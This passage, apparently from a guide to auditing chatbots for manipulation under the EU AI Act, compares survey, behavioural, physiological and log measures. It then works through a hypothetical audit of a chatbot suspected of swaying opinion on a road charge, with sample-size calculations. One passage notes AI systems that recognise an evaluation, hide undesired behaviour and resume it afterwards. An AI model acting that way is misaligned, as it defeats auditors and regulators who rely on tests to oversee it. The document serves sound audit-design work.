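| Instrument | What it captures | Main error | Cost | Usual scale | Ease of gaming |
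|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Beliefs, attitudes, stated preferences and moods | People misjudge their state or adjust their answers | A few pounds per person | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Easy for participants, who can give any answer |
| Behavioural outcomes | Actions, and preferences only indirectly | Cost and opportunity change actions without a change of mind | Survey costs plus any money at stake | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Harder for participants, but a company can choose an action its AI rarely affects |
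| Body signals | Arousal, and sometimes whether a feeling is pleasant | The same signal fits several states | High per person, because of equipment and staff time | Usually dozens | Hard for participants, but researchers can choose among many measures |
| Logs | What people type, click and return to | No comparison group, and little about life outside the app | Low for the company, but outsiders need access | Thousands to millions | Easy for the company, which decides what to record and share |

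Combining instruments helps because their weaknesses differ. If a participant's survey answer and donation shift in the same direction, politeness can explain both only if she was willing to give up money as well as move a slider. A second survey with the same wording would add much less, because politeness could distort both surveys.

An auditor can make gaming harder by publishing the main measures and the method of analysis before collecting data. It is also better to test the public version of the chatbot through ordinary accounts. The Commission's guidelines describe AI systems that learn to recognise an evaluation, stop their undesired behaviour and resume it afterwards. A company could get the same result by giving auditors a more careful version.

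The AI Act limits the use of body signals in particular. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes most other emotion recognition systems as high-risk. A company therefore couldn't audit an AI office assistant by using another AI system to detect frustration in employees' faces. Systems made and used only for scientific research are exempt, but data protection law still applies to them. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a pulse, so these rules don't cover software that estimates mood from typed words alone.

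### An audit of a suspect chatbot

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre, and a regulator suspects that a popular chatbot makes people more favourable to the charge. Sharma and colleagues' method for auditing recommenders also works here. The auditor changes which chatbot people use. The main outcomes are people's support for the charge, on a scale from 0 to 100, and whether they sign a real petition in favour of it.

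A week before the experiment, participants rate the charge in a survey that also covers unrelated subjects. A computer then randomly assigns them to discuss the charge with either the suspect chatbot or a comparison chatbot instructed to give balanced arguments. Since both groups discuss the charge, merely hearing about it can't explain a difference between them. But if the comparison chatbot also favours the charge, the audit will underestimate the suspect chatbot's effect.

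Everyone then rates the charge again and sees the same two petitions, one for it and one against. Showing both avoids a problem in the DeepMind experiments, where people saw only the petition that matched their final opinion.

The auditor has to decide how small an effect the audit should be able to detect. For a difference in average ratings, the number of people needed is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

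To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent and have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the auditor uses the values 1.96 and 0.84 to calculate the sample size. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 / 2)² = 2,450 people in each group. If people's earlier ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones, the auditor can adjust for the earlier ratings, which multiplies the number needed in each group by 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, and reduces it to about 880.

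Signing needs a larger sample. If 10 per cent of the comparison group sign and the suspect chatbot raises this to 12 per cent, the calculation is

people per group = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,830

An audit with only the 880 people needed for the opinion rating would miss this rise in signing nearly three times out of four. The auditor might then conclude that the chatbot changed opinions but not actions, when the study was too small to detect the effect on actions.

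Testing two main outcomes also raises the risk of a false alarm. The auditor can allow a 2.5 per cent risk for each outcome instead of 5 per cent, which raises the sample sizes by about a fifth. The test of signing then requires about 4,640 people per group.

### Adding a follow-up, a mood measure and a debriefing

A month later, the auditor sends participants a message with £1 to give to one of ten local organisations. One campaigns for the charge and another against it, and the message mentions neither the chatbot nor traffic. This choice is *unprompted*, because nobody has just asked participants about the charge. They rate the charge again only after donating, since being asked about it would remind them of the experiment.

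If a quarter of people don't return, the auditor should start with about 5,100 per group to have 3,830 left. Starting with 5,100 is enough to test signing on the first day by the stricter standard, and the 3,830 who return would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent in the later choice by the ordinary standard. An effect on the follow-up rating is harder to detect. If 40 per cent of a 2-point effect remains, as in the British persuasion experiments, the audit would detect the remaining 0.8 points only about 64 per cent of the time, even with a correlation of 0.8 between the first and last ratings.

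Paying everyone £12 an hour for a 5-minute first survey, a 25-minute session and a 10-minute follow-up would cost about £84,000, including the money for the organisations. That is affordable for a large AI company but a serious expense for most university researchers.

The auditor also asks people how good or bad they feel just before and just after the conversation. This can show whether the chatbot frightened or flattered them, although it measures a passing emotion more than a mood. A short well-being questionnaire at the start and after a month measures mood better, but one conversation is unlikely to affect mood over that time. An audit of a companion chatbot would need a trial lasting weeks, like those described earlier.

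Body signals aren't necessary here, because they could show that a sentence about traffic deaths startled people, but not whether it made them support the charge. Logs would be more useful, if the company shares them. They would show how many users ask about the charge, and whether the chatbot gives them the same kind of answers it gave participants. If one user in 200 asks, and support rises by 2 points among those who do, average support among all users rises by only 0.01 points.

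Finally, the auditor explains the study to participants and corrects any false claims. Akbulut and colleagues used a video and a written explanation, and checked that people had understood with a compulsory quiz. Understanding may not undo the influence, because in the autocomplete experiments people's opinions stayed shifted even after the researchers told them about the bias. The auditor should therefore ask for one more rating after the debriefing.

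Waiting a month to debrief people is reasonable when the topic is a road charge, but not when they may have received dangerous health advice. An audit of a medical chatbot should correct mistakes immediately, even though it then can't measure how long the uncorrected effect would have lasted.

### How to read the results

Suppose support rises by 2 points, signing rises by 2 percentage points, and more people still choose the organisation that favours the charge a month later. This is strong evidence that the chatbot had a lasting influence on people. But a chatbot could produce the same results with accurate facts about air pollution, so they wouldn't prove a breach of Article 5. The auditor would also have to find manipulative or deceptive techniques in the transcripts, and show that these techniques impaired people's decisions and were likely to cause significant harm.

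If opinion rises but signing doesn't, people may have moved closer to acting without doing so, like the woman who became more hopeful about her bus route but still stayed at home. They may also have changed their answers to please the researchers, though this is less likely here because both groups discussed the same subject. The auditor should check the uncertainty in the signing estimate before choosing an explanation. With 5,100 people per group, an estimated rise of 0.5 percentage points would have a 95 per cent interval from about −0.7 to 1.7, which wouldn't rule out a meaningful effect on behaviour.

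If signing rises but opinion doesn't, the chatbot may have mobilised people who already supported the charge, or told them where to find the petition. This result would satisfy a purely behavioural test more easily than the previous one, even if nobody's view of the charge changed. The auditor can check whether the extra signatures came from people who supported the charge a week earlier. The transcripts would show whether the chatbot gave people useful information or invented a deadline.

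Effects that appear on the first day and vanish within a month suggest temporary influence. Such influence may matter little for someone who asks about the charge once, but it could matter a great deal if thousands ask the day before a referendum. Daily use of the chatbot might also renew the effect before it fades, which a study of a single conversation can't test.

The opposite result needs more caution, when there is no change at first but the later choice differs. The effect could be real, since a chatbot might give people a reason they accept only after thinking about it. But the more outcomes an auditor measures, the more likely it is that one will differ by chance. With five independent outcomes, each tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent. Unless the later choice was a main outcome from the start, the auditor should repeat the study before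 accusing anyone.

Mood can change when opinions don't. If people feel worse after using the suspect chatbot but support the charge no more than before, the chatbot has upset them without persuading them, and the auditor should report that as a separate effect. If the auditor also recorded body signals, a faster pulse wouldn't justify overruling people's reports that they feel calm.

Transcripts and outcomes can also conflict. Slanted answers are a reason for the company to fix the chatbot even if opinions don't change, but they aren't evidence that it has changed people's opinions. If opinions change but the answers look fair, the auditor should check which facts the chatbot left out, because true statements can add up to a one-sided account.

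An audit that finds no effect can still be informative if the auditor states which effects it rules out. With 5,100 people per group and the earlier rating, an estimated effect of zero on opinion would have an interval of about 0.6 points either way. But an average near zero can hide opposite changes, for example if a chatbot agrees with everyone and so strengthens both sides' views. The auditor should therefore plan to compare the groups separately among initial supporters and initial opponents. If each makes up half the sample, each comparison would have about 2,550 people per group, well above the 880 needed to detect a 2-point change.

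The same caution applies when the average moves. A 2-point rise could mean that everyone moved by 2 points, or that one person in 25 moved by 50 points and nobody else moved. The second would be much more worrying if those people had made an important decision because of the shift. The auditor can compare how many people in each group moved by at least 20 points, but can't say which of them the chatbot influenced, because individual change scores contain too much random error.
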